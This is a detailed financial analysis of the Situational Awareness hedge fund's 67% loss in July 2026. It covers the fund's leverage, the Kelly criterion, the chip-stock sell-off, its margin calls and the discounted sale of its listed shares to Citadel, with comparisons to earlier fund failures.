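Nebius, SanDisk, Micron and CoreWeave each fell between 27% and 54% in July, according to reports collected in SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). Dividing the fund's 67% loss by those falls gives an exposure of 1.2 to 2.5 times its equity. If the fund had started July with an exposure of 4 times its equity and kept its positions, even a 27% fall would have left it owing its lenders more than its assets were worth.

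The fund's reported size implies similar leverage. After the sale it had repaid its loans, so the roughly $10 billion it had left should have been close to its equity. If that was what remained after a 67% loss, its equity at the end of June was about $30 billion. The $45 billion of assets that Son reported for early July would mean leverage of 1.5 times. Moontower gives a peak of just over $25 billion, and if that was equity, leverage would be 1.8 times. Both calculations ignore money that investors added or withdrew in July.

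The widely reported loss of $35 billion also appears to be wrong. The Free Press and Blockworks both give that figure, which is the fall in assets from $45 billion to $10 billion. If equity fell from $30 billion to $10 billion, investors lost $20 billion, and the other $15 billion was debt that the fund repaid. Blockworks also says that all the lost money was borrowed, but the lenders were repaid and the fund's investors took the loss.

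The reports of 3 or 4 could still be true even though the implied exposure is about 2. The private holdings may not have lost value in July, which would lower the average. The fund also sold shares during the month, so later falls affected a smaller portfolio. The reported ratio may also date from the last week, when losses had already raised it. If a fund starts with $200 of positions on $100 of equity and its shares fall 30%, it has $140 of positions on $40 of equity, so its ratio rises from 2 to 3.5 without any new borrowing.

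Moontower's warning that a further 25% fall would have wiped out the investors holds only if the whole fund was leveraged 4 times. If only the listed shares were, such a fall would have wiped out the equity behind them, but the private stakes would still have had some value. The fund might then have had to sell some of those stakes to cover any remaining debt.

### Why the short positions did not help

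Hedge funds take short positions partly for protection. A fund with $100 of equity might own $200 of AI suppliers' shares and have a $100 short position in software companies. If the whole stock market falls 10%, the fund loses $20 on the suppliers and makes $10 on the short position.

In July, most of the AI shares that Aschenbrenner favored fell more than 30% in two weeks, while shares of the software companies he had bet against, including Salesforce and Intuit, rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press. With 30% moves like these, the fund in the example loses $60 on the suppliers and $30 on software, which leaves it with $10. Without the short position, it would have kept $40.

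In *The Situational Awareness Collapse*, Baijal, who teaches risk management at Columbia, argues that both halves of the portfolio were bets on investors' enthusiasm for AI. When investors doubted that AI would spread quickly, they had reason to pay less for chip makers and more for the companies that AI was supposed to replace. A fund that is forced to close its positions can make these price moves worse, because it closes a short position by buying the shares back, which tends to raise their price.

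The overall stock market showed little sign of trouble. Baijal notes that the S&P 500 stayed near its record high throughout, and SimCorp's *Equity Risk Monitor Highlights* (2026) found flat or falling risk in all but one of the indices it tracks for the last week of July. Individual stocks moved much more. On July 30 the returns of S&P 500 companies were more spread out than on all but two of the 2,855 trading days since September 2015, according to Acadian's *Crazy days in the stock market* (2026). Microsoft alone rose 16% that day. These moves did not cause the fund's losses, because Citadel had bought its shares before the market opened, but they show that a calm index is a poor guide to a portfolio like this one.

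The short positions would have helped in an ordinary market fall, but they did not protect the fund against its largest risk, a loss of faith in AI.

The puts on chip stocks the fund held at the end of March were better suited to that danger, but it is not known whether the fund still had them in July. Micron puts with a strike price near the stock's March level would have helped little anyway, since even a 54% fall in July would have left the stock at about $530, well above that level.

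An invented example shows how these factors could combine. Suppose the fund had $100 of equity at the end of June, with $30 in private stakes that kept their value and $70 supporting $140 of AI shares. It also had a $30 short position in software.

| Source of loss | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall 35% | 35% of $140 | $49 |
| Software shares rise 30% | 30% of $30 | $9 |
| Sale at a 10% discount | 10% of the remaining $91 | $9 |
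| Total | | $67 |

Just before the sale, the listed portfolio would have had $91 of shares and $12 of equity. That is equity of about 13%, below the 15% in the earlier examples, so the lenders would have been demanding more collateral. Yet the fund would have started the month with gross exposure of only 2 times its equity. Many other combinations give the same total, and this one does not account for any shares sold earlier in July.

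### The Kelly criterion and the "full Kelly" charge

After the collapse, Cliff Asness, the head of the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly" belongs on the list of things one should be situationally aware of. He was referring to the Kelly criterion, the bet-sizing rule that Brown used to argue that the 439% gain was mostly luck.

For a bet that pays even money, the rule is to stake a share of one's money equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With a 55% chance of winning, that is 10% on each bet. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 such bets if the bettor wins 55 and loses 45, the expected result.

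| Stake per bet | Money after 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 5% (half Kelly) | $146 |
| 10% (full Kelly) | $165 |
| 20% (twice Kelly) | $99 |
| 30% (three times Kelly) | $20 |

The odds favor the bettor in every row, but someone who stakes 30% typically loses most of their money. The average result at that stake is still about $1,900, because a few lucky bettors win enormous sums. Someone who sees only those winners would conclude that large bets work.

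Overestimating the odds has the same effect as betting too much. If the true chance of winning is 52%, the right stake is 4%. A bettor who believes it is 55% and keeps staking 10% will have about $90 after 52 wins and 48 losses. This is one reason many professionals bet half the Kelly amount or less. As the table shows, half Kelly gives up only about a quarter of the growth rate and halves the swings.

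Brown assumed a yearly return above cash (the edge) of 40% and volatility of 50%. Under those assumptions, Kelly's rule gave the portfolio leverage of 1.6 times. At leverage L, the growth rate above cash is roughly L times the edge, minus half of L² times volatility squared. The next table gives the typical yearly result above cash for a true edge of 40% and for one of 20%.

| Leverage | Edge of 40% | Edge of 20% |
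|---|---|---|
| 1 time | +32% | +8% |
| 1.6 times | +38% | 0% |
| 2 times | +35% | −10% |
| 3 times | +8% | −41% |
| 4 times | −33% | −70% |

Whether Situational Awareness went "full Kelly" depends on which leverage figure is right. If the whole fund was leveraged 4 times, Asness understated the size of its bet, which was two and a half times the Kelly amount even with the generous 40% edge. At 2 times, which fits the July loss better, the fund would have been only a little above the Kelly amount. The Free Press's definition of full Kelly, chasing the highest return without the slightest regard for losses, describes betting far more than the rule allows.

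Brown's 50% figure for volatility is probably too low for this portfolio, though. It implies a typical monthly swing of about 14%, and several of the fund's main holdings fell two to four times that much in July, all at the same time. With volatility of 80% and the same 40% edge, the best leverage is about 0.6 times, which means holding more than a third of the money in cash. Any borrowing would then have been overbetting. Aschenbrenner's edge may have been larger than 40%, but it would have to be 128% a year to justify leverage of 2 times at 80% volatility.

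Richard Craib, a quantitative investor whom Moontower quotes, puts the fund's own volatility at about 150%. Craib, who had Anthropic's model Claude do the math, calculates that this volatility reduced growth by about 113 percentage points a year (half of 1.5 squared) and that the fund had a roughly even chance of ruin over its life. His 150% corresponds to 3 times leverage on Brown's 50% volatility figure. If the fund's leverage was closer to 2 times, the same assumption gives 100% volatility and a reduction of 50 points, so his estimate of the chance of ruin may be too high.

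A large loss doesn't prove overbetting. Even a bettor who follows Kelly exactly has a 50% chance of being down by half at some point, as Moontower notes from the book *Fortune's Formula*. By the same mathematics, the chance of being down by two-thirds at some point is one in three. But losing two-thirds in a single month should almost never happen with Brown's figures of 1.6 times leverage and 50% volatility, so the fund had more leverage, more volatile shares, or both.

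The safe amount of leverage also depends on how varied the positions are. Brown thinks Citadel almost certainly has more gross exposure than Situational Awareness ever did, but Citadel spreads the money over thousands of positions and quickly cuts managers who lose. From a Financial Times count of 20 employees, he also infers that nobody at Situational Awareness was responsible for limiting leverage. A headcount can't establish that, because the fund may have had limits that were too loose or that assumed its software bets would offset its chip bets.

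## From falling chip stocks to margin calls in July 2026

Chip stocks peaked on June 22, 2026, a week before the end of a half-year in which the fund gained 439%. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which follows 30 large chip companies, had doubled in the first six months of the year, according to van Doorn (2026) in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*. In July it fell 21%, its worst month since October 2008, and its companies lost $2.2 trillion of market value, according to Vlastelica (2026) in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*. The index rose 8.3% over the last two trading days of July, so at its low point, the close on Wednesday, July 29, when Situational Awareness was looking for a buyer, it was down about 27% for the month.

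### Why AI suppliers' shares fell

Investors worried most about capital spending. The largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers, and their shareholders had begun to doubt that the spending could continue. In mid-July, cheap open-source models from China added to those doubts, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal reconstruction of the fund's last days before the sale. If developers could get similar results with less computing, they would need fewer chips.

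*Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) also cites higher borrowing costs, which make debt-financed data centers less profitable. Traders also feared that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in the last week of July. The Fed left rates unchanged, but three of the twelve voters wanted an increase, as bitfinance notes.

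Memory makers were also vulnerable because their profits came from a shortage. Prices of flash memory and DRAM, the working memory in computers, each rose about 660% in a year, according to Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026). Earlier memory booms ended when supply caught up. One fund manager told Vlastelica that the industry's profit margins were so far above normal that the only question was when they would shrink. Shares of Nvidia and Broadcom, which design AI processors, rose in July, so investors weren't abandoning AI hardware altogether.

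Micron lost 15.5% and SanDisk 23.3% in the first two trading days of July. On July 7, Samsung's quarterly results set off another round of selling, and SK Hynix fell 6%, according to Morningstar's *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (2026). SK Hynix gained more than 12% on its first day on the Nasdaq, July 10. Yang, Hunter and Chauhan reported in *SK Hynix plunges after Nasdaq debut as memory chip euphoria cools* that its Seoul shares dropped more than 15% the following Monday, their biggest one-day fall in nearly two decades. By Friday, July 17, the chip index was down 18.2% for the month.

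South Korea's stock market had the most violent swings. SK Hynix and Samsung make up more than half of the Kospi, the country's main share index, and individual investors had put about 78 trillion won ($54 billion) into Kospi shares in May and June, according to *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026). Many had borrowed to do it. OTP Bank's *Forty Days of Madness on the South Korean Stock Market* puts Korean margin loans at nearly 39 trillion won (about $27 billion) at the end of June.

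When prices fell, Korean brokers sold the shares that investors had bought with borrowed money. SK Hynix fell 14.65% on July 28, according to Financial News (2026). *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records*, by Hunter, Wee and Lee, reports that the company announced a sixfold rise in profit the next day, which was less than investors had hoped for, and its shares fell another 9.6%, for a two-day loss of 23%. The Kospi rebounded 18% on July 31, but this was a day too late to help Situational Awareness.

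The next table shows how far the fund's best-known holdings fell. The full-month figures for SanDisk, Nebius and Micron come from Zhao Ying (2026), on Wallstreetcn. Bloom's comes from The Motley Fool's *Why Bloom Energy Stock Crashed in July* (2026), and SK Hynix's from Lee and Cha. Most of the figures in the middle column come from Valyu's *Situationally Unaware* (2026), which describes them as month-end numbers, but they fit better with prices before the late rebound. The middle column's Micron figure comes from Faber, who was writing on the morning of July 30.

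| Company | Fall before the rebound | Fall for all of July |
|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | more than 50% | 47% |
| Nebius | 43% | 31% |
| CoreWeave | 36% | no figure |
| SK Hynix (Seoul) | no figure | 35% |
| Bloom Energy | no figure | 32% |
| Micron | more than 35% | 29% |

For a borrower the middle column matters more, because lenders value collateral at the day's prices.

### From the July 24 letter to the sale

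Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors on Friday, July 24. He acknowledged the losses, particularly in Asian technology stocks, but argued that prices were more attractive than at any time since early 2025. He said a possible stock-market listing of Anthropic could lift AI shares later in the year. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) quotes him as writing that it seemed "a particularly good time to add funds".

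The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses* reports that investors had until August 1 to add money, but Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness seeks fresh capital after tech sell-off* (2026) reports that they could add it from that date. Money that arrived on August 1 would have come too late to meet the previous week's margin calls.

It is hard to tell how much trouble Aschenbrenner thought he was in when he wrote the letter. The chip index had already lost nearly a fifth of its value, and a fund with borrowed money must have lost far more. Over the next three trading days, several of his main holdings fell 30% or more, according to Kim (2026), who writes a newsletter on technology stocks. A fund that looked uncomfortable but safe on Friday could have been close to failing by Wednesday. The letter's optimism may have been sincere, but a sharp fall in prices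 was a danger as well as an opportunity for a fund with this much debt.

The banks had moved from weekly to daily reviews of the fund, according to bitfinance, which doesn't date the change. In the week of July 27 the fund began selling shares to meet margin calls, and by Wednesday it had met them all. Faber named Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase as prime brokers working with the fund to meet its margin requirements, and Valyu reports that all three had issued margin calls by July 30. Citigroup was also a lender, but none of these accounts specifies what it demanded or how much money any of the banks wanted.

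Two other banks, Jefferies and Barclays, had earlier decided not to lend to the fund. An executive at a prime broker that turned the fund down told the Journal that Aschenbrenner's unshakable confidence was a warning sign.

On Tuesday, July 28, a Citadel executive contacted Sven Khatri, who had recently joined Situational Awareness from Citadel. On Wednesday the fund asked existing investors and lenders for money, offered some investors the chance to buy assets from the portfolio, and tried to sell part of its Anthropic stake. It also negotiated with Citadel and a rival firm, Millennium, over its listed shares. A source cited by Hedgeweek described the approaches to investors and lenders as opportunistic, but people who received calls that day got a different impression. A representative of the fund offered some of its Anthropic stake to David Mann, who runs a family office with its own Anthropic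 shares, on condition that he complete the deal overnight. Mann concluded that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell".

The Financial Times reported the fund's heavy losses late that evening. Talks continued, and Citadel won in the early hours of Thursday, July 30. The two sides finished signing at about 9:10 a.m., 20 minutes before the US market opened. Another sharp fall after the open could have brought margin calls that the fund couldn't meet, and its banks could then have sold the shares themselves.

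Li Dan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports on Wallstreetcn that the fund opened emergency talks on Wednesday and reached a deal in less than 24 hours. This fits the Journal's version if Tuesday's contact was only a first approach.

In a second letter, sent that Thursday as his wedding guests arrived in California, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July and had no leverage left. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," he wrote, according to Sen and Saini (2026). Permanent capital impairment is a loss that remains even if prices later rise, because the fund has already had to sell.

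### How the selling fed on itself

Aschenbrenner compared the month to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". In an ordinary bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, and their withdrawals can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Many of the fund's investors had agreed to leave their money in for years, so the pressure came from lenders and other traders instead. It worked roughly like this:

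1. AI suppliers' shares fell and software shares rose, which reduced the fund's equity while its debts stayed the same.
2. The banks demanded more cash or collateral.
3. The fund sold shares to raise the cash.
4. With few buyers around, its sales pushed prices lower. Aschenbrenner wrote that "market liquidity dried up", meaning that the fund could no longer sell much without moving the price.
5. Other traders noticed and bet on further sales, which reduced the fund's equity again.

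Rivals had several ways to identify the seller. Prime brokers send their clients regular reports on what hedge funds are doing as a group, and in July these showed borrowing against technology shares falling. Aschenbrenner's 13F filings had made the kinds of stocks he favored well known. Between July 24 and 28, Nebius, Bloom Energy, SanDisk and Core Scientific fell between 9% and 24%, while Adobe, AppLovin and Figma, software companies he had bet against, rose. A trader who knew the portfolio could see that his holdings and his bets against software were both losing money. Zhao also describes unusual trading in put options on the fund's holdings, and bitfinance reports that other hedge funds shared what they knew.

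Rivals who expected a forced sale could short the shares first and buy them back more cheaply afterward. Their early selling also lowered the price of the shares the fund held, which made the forced sale more likely.

Whether traders deliberately attacked the fund is disputed. John Pfeffer, an investor in the fund from the start, told the Journal that it felt as if Aschenbrenner "was being hunted". The analytics firm S3 Partners concluded that short sellers had not singled him out and that the losses came from "highly concentrated positions in crowded trades", according to Valyu. Data on short positions record how many shares traders have bet against, but not their reasons. The data also leave out rivals who owned the same shares and sold first, which would have hurt the fund just as much.

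Many funds evidently held some version of Aschenbrenner's portfolio and were exiting it at the same time. About 16% of Goldman's lending to hedge funds was exposed to AI memory stocks, according to data Valyu cites. On July 29 the Japanese memory maker Kioxia fell 13.9%, while out-of-favor Japanese shares such as Nintendo and Sony jumped. Jon Withaar, a portfolio manager at Pictet, told Hunter and colleagues that this was a forced unwinding of both long and short positions.

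Thursday's rebound offers a rough test of whether the fund's troubles had depressed prices. If they had, the end of the forced selling should have helped smaller stocks the most, since a large holder has more effect on their prices. By 10:50 that morning, IREN was up 26%, Core Scientific almost 21% and Riot Platforms, another bitcoin miner, 20%, while two much larger companies, Micron and AMD, were up only 8.4% and 7.3%. This pattern fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because Microsoft had just reported strong results and shares of former bitcoin miners tend to swing more than those of large chip companies.

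*Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) goes further and reports that the fund dragged down prices across equity markets. Its source was explaining a loss at Jane Street, a trading firm that had money in the fund and had also made bad bets in Asia. The dates count against this broader claim. Most of the chip index's July fall had happened by July 17, and the first reported sales to meet margin calls came ten days later. The fund may have been cutting its positions earlier, and there are hints of this in the brokers' reports, but its listed portfolio was tiny compared with a $2.2 trillion fall. The forced sales and the rivals' bets did not start the decline, but they probably made the last week much worse for the fund's smaller holdings.

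### Had the fund's borrowing driven memory stocks up?

If forced selling could push prices down, buying with borrowed money could earlier have pushed them up. Part of the fund's 439% gain would then have existed only on paper, because its purchases would have raised the price of shares it already owned above what it could get by selling them.

Micron was far too large for the fund's buying to explain much of its rise. A 29% fall erased $374 billion of its value in July, so the company was worth about $1.29 trillion at the end of June. The fund's $5.6 billion position was 0.4% of that. Micron had gained roughly $900 billion since the end of March. Even on the generous assumption that every dollar the fund spent added $5 to the company's value, its buying would explain only about 3% of the increase. SK Hynix was also worth more than $1 trillion by late May, according to Fundstrat's *Memory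 And Storage Stocks Are on a Tear* (2026). In May and June, Korean individuals bought shares worth more than the fund's reported assets at their peak.

The fund's purchases could have moved SanDisk's share price more easily because the company is smaller, but their timing suggests they weren't the main reason it rose. In the first quarter of 2026 the price rose 168%, while the fund's holding grew only about 8%, to 1.14 million shares. In the second quarter the fund bought heavily, and by June 30 it held about 2.5 million shares, worth $5.7 billion. The price more than tripled that quarter, and the fund's purchases may have contributed a little, but memory prices had been soaring all year, which gave other investors a reason to buy too.

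Aschenbrenner's imitators could have multiplied his effect, but they probably didn't in Micron's case, because the filing they saw in May showed puts on the stock.

The suspicion is more reasonable for hedge funds as a group. According to Goldman data cited by Valyu, their borrowing grew more in the first five months of 2026 than in any comparable period since 2016. That money, along with the Korean margin loans, could have lifted memory stocks well beyond what chip prices justified, and it made the fall steeper when the lenders wanted it back. Situational Awareness was one of many borrowers. Its buying is more likely to have moved the shares of former bitcoin miners, where a few hundred million dollars is a large sum.

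### How much investors lost

News reports give three numbers for the loss that cannot all describe the same thing. Son reported that assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion, a drop of $35 billion, or 78%. Aschenbrenner wrote in his letter that the fund lost 67%. A 67% loss on $45 billion is about $30 billion and leaves $15 billion, which are The Next Web's figures. Zhao gives both totals and attributes the larger one to a broader measure of assets, but doesn't explain what it includes.

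The simplest explanation is that the $45 billion included borrowed money, so the $35 billion loss figure includes repaid loans. The 67% loss should be measured on the investors' own money, because funds report returns to investors that way. If the remaining $10 billion was fund equity, investors had about $30 billion at the end of June and lost $20 billion.

An earlier report supports the $30 billion figure. Barchart (2026), citing the Journal, reported that the fund had more than $20 billion at the end of May. The 46% gain in June would have turned $20 billion into about $29 billion. For the investors to have had $45 billion of their own by the end of June, they would have needed about $31 billion at the end of May, or a great deal of new money in June.

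New money may account for some of it. Jane Street told its lenders that its stake was flat for the year, as Doherty and colleagues report, although the fund was up 80%. This is probably because Jane Street added money late, at much higher prices. Suppose it had $100 in the fund at New Year, which grew to $180 by the end of July. Adding about $120 at the end of June and losing 67% of it would have wiped out that $80 gain. If other investors did the same, fund equity could have been well above $30 billion.

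The $45 billion figure doesn't work as the total positions of a fund leveraged 4 times. The fund's equity would have been about $11 billion, and a 67% loss would have left less than $4 billion. But the Anthropic stake alone was worth about $5 billion, according to the Financial Times report that Li relays. CTech mistakenly applies the 67% to a $16 billion portfolio of listed shares, which is the reported size of what the fund sold at the end of July, after most of the losses.

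One set of figures fits most of the reporting. Faber called Situational Awareness a $24 billion fund on the morning of the sale. If that was its size just before the deal, the $16 billion of listed shares made up two-thirds of it, as Son's source said, and the other $8 billion would be private stakes. The debts in the table are inferred from the other numbers.

| | Start of July | Just before the sale | After the sale |
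|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $45 billion | $24 billion | $10 billion |
| Debt | $15 billion | $12.4 billion | none |
| Fund equity | $30 billion | $11.6 billion | $10 billion |

Selling the shares at a 10% discount would have raised $14.4 billion, enough to repay the banks and leave $2 billion in cash alongside the private stakes. The loss comes to $20 billion, or 67%. Just before the sale, the $16 billion of listed shares would have been backed by only $3.6 billion of equity. That is leverage of 4.4 times, close to the reported 400%, though the fund as a whole was leveraged only about 2 times.

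This reconstruction is uncertain. The $24 billion may have been an old estimate that Faber used only to identify the fund, since Hedgeweek was still calling it a $20 billion fund that week. The table also leaves out the listed shares that the fund kept. And bitfinance values the private stakes at more than $10 billion, not $8 billion. If that is right, the widely quoted $10 billion may cover only the private stakes, and The Next Web's $15 billion becomes more plausible as a total.

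No published source gives the fund's equity on June 30 in dollars, so the July loss can only be estimated. Investors probably lost between $20 billion and $30 billion, and the evidence from May suggests the loss was nearer $20 billion.

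## The sale to Citadel, who gained from it, and earlier fund failures

On the morning of July 30, Situational Awareness sold about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel in a single transaction. Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, had spoken to Aschenbrenner and then stayed up all night with four senior executives to study the positions and how easily Citadel could resell them, as Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen reported for Reuters the next day.

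Millennium and Jane Street also bid, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel posts strong July gains following acquisition of Situational Awareness equity portfolio*. Jane Street had money in the fund, so a low price would have helped it as a buyer and hurt it as an investor. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan coordinated the sale, according to the Financial Times report that Li relays.

The losing bids are not public, so Citadel may have won on price, speed or both. The newsletter writer Ghose (2026) points out in *Citadel pounces* that a buyer had to know the stocks and have financing ready before the fund called, because there was no time to study the stocks or raise the money afterwards. He adds that Citadel makes large decisions centrally, while Millennium divides its money among separate teams with strict risk limits. That would have made it easier for Citadel to take on one huge, concentrated portfolio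 overnight.

Citrini, a market commentator whom Ghose quotes, had expected the fund's investors to supply the money, since people who had backed Aschenbrenner were unlikely to lose faith in AI over six bad weeks. They may well have kept their faith, but the fund needed a very large sum by morning, and few people keep that much in cash.

### All the listed shares, or only those bought with borrowed money

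Reports differ on how much of the portfolio Citadel bought. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) reports that the fund sold its "public book" (its listed positions), and Yang Chen also writes that it had to sell all of them. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Citadel bought only the part the fund had financed with borrowed money. Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses*, which summarizes Reuters, reports the same.

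The second version, in which the fund kept some listed shares, is more likely. The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and the Financial Times all reported it, while the first version comes from short summaries that may have left out the shares the fund kept. The shares "financed with borrowed money" were probably those that the prime brokers held as security for their loans, and the fund could have owned others outright.

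The $16 billion is also less precise than it looks. Li gives it as the value of what the fund sold, but Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues give it as the value of the whole listed portfolio, most of which the fund sold. (A much smaller figure, $4 billion, appears in an article by Li Jia and Yang Chen (2026) on Wallstreetcn. They seem to have confused the purchase with Citadel's later resales.)

Citadel paid about 10% less than the market price, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s crisis investing playbook back in focus after AI hedge fund rescue*. The reports don't explain whether Citadel also took over the fund's short positions or, if it did, how the discount applied to them.

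### Why one buyer can be cheaper than many

The market price applies only to the next few thousand shares. A fund that sells billions of dollars' worth pushes the price down as it sells, so accepting 10% less than the market price is not necessarily giving money away.

Suppose a fund has to sell $100 of shares within a week. It sells a fifth each day, and each day's selling lowers the price by 5% of its starting level. The first fifth sells at 95% of the starting price, the next at 90%, and so on down to 75%. The fund collects $85 in total, which is $5 less than the $90 it would get from one buyer at a 10% discount.

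The buyer can still make a profit, because it has no deadline. If it resells the shares over several weeks and the sale of each fifth lowers the price by only 2%, it collects $94 for shares that cost it $90. Other traders also have less reason to bet against a seller that can stop at any time.

In this example, selling piece by piece costs three times the daily price drop, so selling to a single buyer is better only if each day's selling would lower the price by more than 3.3%. A drop that large is plausible for a former bitcoin miner but much less so for a company as large as Micron. On the Micron shares alone, 10% was probably far more than the fund's own selling would have cost. Citadel was also charging for the risk that prices would keep falling before it could resell, and that charge was high after such a volatile month.

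### What the discount cost the fund's investors

A 10% discount on $16 billion of shares is $1.6 billion. If $16 billion was the price Citadel paid rather than the market value, the discount was nearly $1.8 billion. If Citadel bought only $14 billion of a $16 billion portfolio, it was $1.4 billion.

The investors bore the whole discount, since the fund owed its lenders the same amount whatever price it got. If fund equity was about $30 billion at the end of June and $10 billion after the sale, the discount accounts for a little over 5 percentage points of the 67% loss. On those figures, someone with $100 in the fund on June 30 had about $33 left, and would have had about $39 if Citadel had paid the full market price. The New York Times put the fund's peak at more than $30 billion, with tens of billions more borrowed, according to *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina,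 2026). That supports the $30 billion estimate of the investors' own money, though it suggests the fund's debts were larger than other reports imply.

Waiting could have turned out better or much worse. The table assumes the fund still owed $12.4 billion against the $16 billion of shares, a debt figure inferred from press reports.

| What the fund does | Proceeds or value of the shares | Left after repaying $12.4 billion |
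|---|---|---|
| Sells on July 30 at a 10% discount | $14.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Waits, and prices rise 8.3% by July 31 | $17.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Waits, prices fall 10%, then sells at a 15% discount | $12.2 billion | $0.2 billion short |
| Waits, prices fall 20%, then sells at a 15% discount | $10.9 billion | $1.5 billion short |

Compared with the second row, which follows the chip index's late-July rebound, selling cost investors about $2.9 billion. In the last two rows, the fund would have had to sell private holdings to cover the shortfall. It had already offered part of its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount on Wednesday, according to The Next Web.

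If the second and third rows had been the only possible outcomes, waiting would have had the better average result as long as the chance of a rise was above 43%. A fund that had met its margin calls, as this one had by Wednesday night, might have been tempted to wait.

But the sale probably caused part of the rise. Sosnick attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller, which immediately improved the balance of supply and demand in the fund's main stocks. If the fund had kept the shares, traders would still have expected it to dump them, and prices would presumably have risen less. The average outcome is also a poor guide for an investor who could be ruined. A further 10% fall would have cost the fund as much as the discount did, and it would still have had the shares to sell. Aschenbrenner was right to accept the steep discount, but he was wrong to let the fund get into a position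 where it needed a buyer.

### What Citadel and the banks earned

Citadel's largest fund, Wellington, gained 5.94% in July, its best month since 2022. Li Jia and Yang Chen report that it had been up only about 0.45% before the last week of the month. Citadel's smaller tactical trading and equities funds gained about 11% and about 14%, both records, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026).

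Citadel has not disclosed how much of this came from the purchase. If the shares it bought for $14.4 billion rose as much as the chip index, they would have been worth about $17.3 billion by the end of July, a profit of $2.9 billion. If Citadel had hedged against price changes right away, it would have kept roughly the $1.6 billion discount. Wellington's late jump suggests a profit of that order. A 5.5% gain on all of the $71 billion that Citadel manages would be $3.9 billion, and some of that must have come from its other positions.

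Griffin told clients in a letter on Friday, August 21, that Citadel had removed more than 80% of the portfolio's overall risk in about three weeks, partly through block trades, which are large sales negotiated privately, often with a single buyer. Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times, reports almost 100 block trades worth more than $4 billion, while Yang Chen, citing CNBC, reports more than 100.

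Those trades covered only about a quarter of a $16 billion portfolio, so most of the reduction in risk must have come from elsewhere. Citadel could have sold shares on the open market or matched them against opposite positions its own traders held. It could also have shorted similar stocks, which would have removed much of the risk without selling any of the portfolio.

The letter casts doubt on The Daily Upside's early August description of Citadel as an owner in no hurry to sell, and on some investors' view that the purchase was a sign of faith in AI stocks. Bawa (2026) argues in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"* that Citadel had planned from the first day to pass the risk on to others, which is how a buyer normally earns a discount.

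Webull's *Did Citadel’s $4 Billion AI Stock Selloff Weigh On MU, SNDK, NBIS?* raises the possibility that this selling held the shares back. Bawa replies that the shares kept rising while Citadel sold. They might have risen faster without the sales, but Citadel did not cause a second collapse. Risk.net, a trade publication, named Citadel its *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) in November and reported that the firm had unwound the positions at a profit, but did not say how large the profit was.

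The banks earned their money mostly before the sale. In September the Financial Times reported that Goldman had made more than $200 million in fees from Situational Awareness in 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Goldman earned fees of over $200m from Situational Awareness*. That made the fund Goldman's largest hedge fund client for prime brokerage. The fees came from lending and trading over the year, so they are not a profit on the Citadel deal.

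The banks' interests differed from the fund's during the sale. A lender that expects full repayment gains nothing if its client gets a better price but could lose a lot if the deal falls through, so it has reason to prefer a quick, certain sale. Citadel and Millennium are also among Goldman's biggest trading clients. Zhitong Finance reported that Griffin's letter thanked the banks' trading and prime brokerage teams, which had served both sides. There is no evidence that the banks steered the fund toward a bad price, and the competing bids gave the fund some protection.

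### How four earlier funds failed

Griffin wrote in the same letter that "Only Citadel could have delivered a solution of this scale on this timeline." Nineteen years earlier, the founder of Sowood Capital, another failing fund, told his clients that "Citadel offered the only immediate and comprehensive solution", according to Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues. Citadel also bought Amaranth Advisors' energy trades in 2006.

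Analysts have compared Situational Awareness with both of those funds and with two larger failures, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998 and Archegos in 2021. In all of them, borrowing turned a bad stretch in the market into a crisis.

| Fund | What it borrowed for | Who could see the total | Who lost money | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | over $100 billion, mostly for bets on small differences between bond prices | only the fund | its partners and investors | 14 financial firms took it over and wound it down |
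| Amaranth, 2006 | natural gas contracts bought with small deposits | its clearing broker, JPMorgan; exchanges saw parts | its investors | it handed its energy trades to JPMorgan and Citadel and closed |
| Sowood, 2007 | corporate debt, partly offset by short positions | probably only the fund | its investors | Citadel bought most of the portfolio; the fund closed |
| Archegos, 2021 | swaps on a few companies' shares | only Archegos | its owner and several banks | the banks seized and sold the shares |
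| Situational Awareness, 2026 | shares of AI suppliers | the fund; each bank saw its own loans | its investors | Citadel bought most of the listed shares; the fund survived |

LTCM had by far the most leverage. A US government working group reported in 1999 that the fund had begun 1998 with $4.8 billion of equity and held more than $125 billion of assets that August, over 25 times as much. At that level, a 4% fall in the assets' value erases the equity. The fund's partners, two of whom had won the Nobel prize in economics, were betting that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August, investors rushed into the safest bonds and the prices moved apart.

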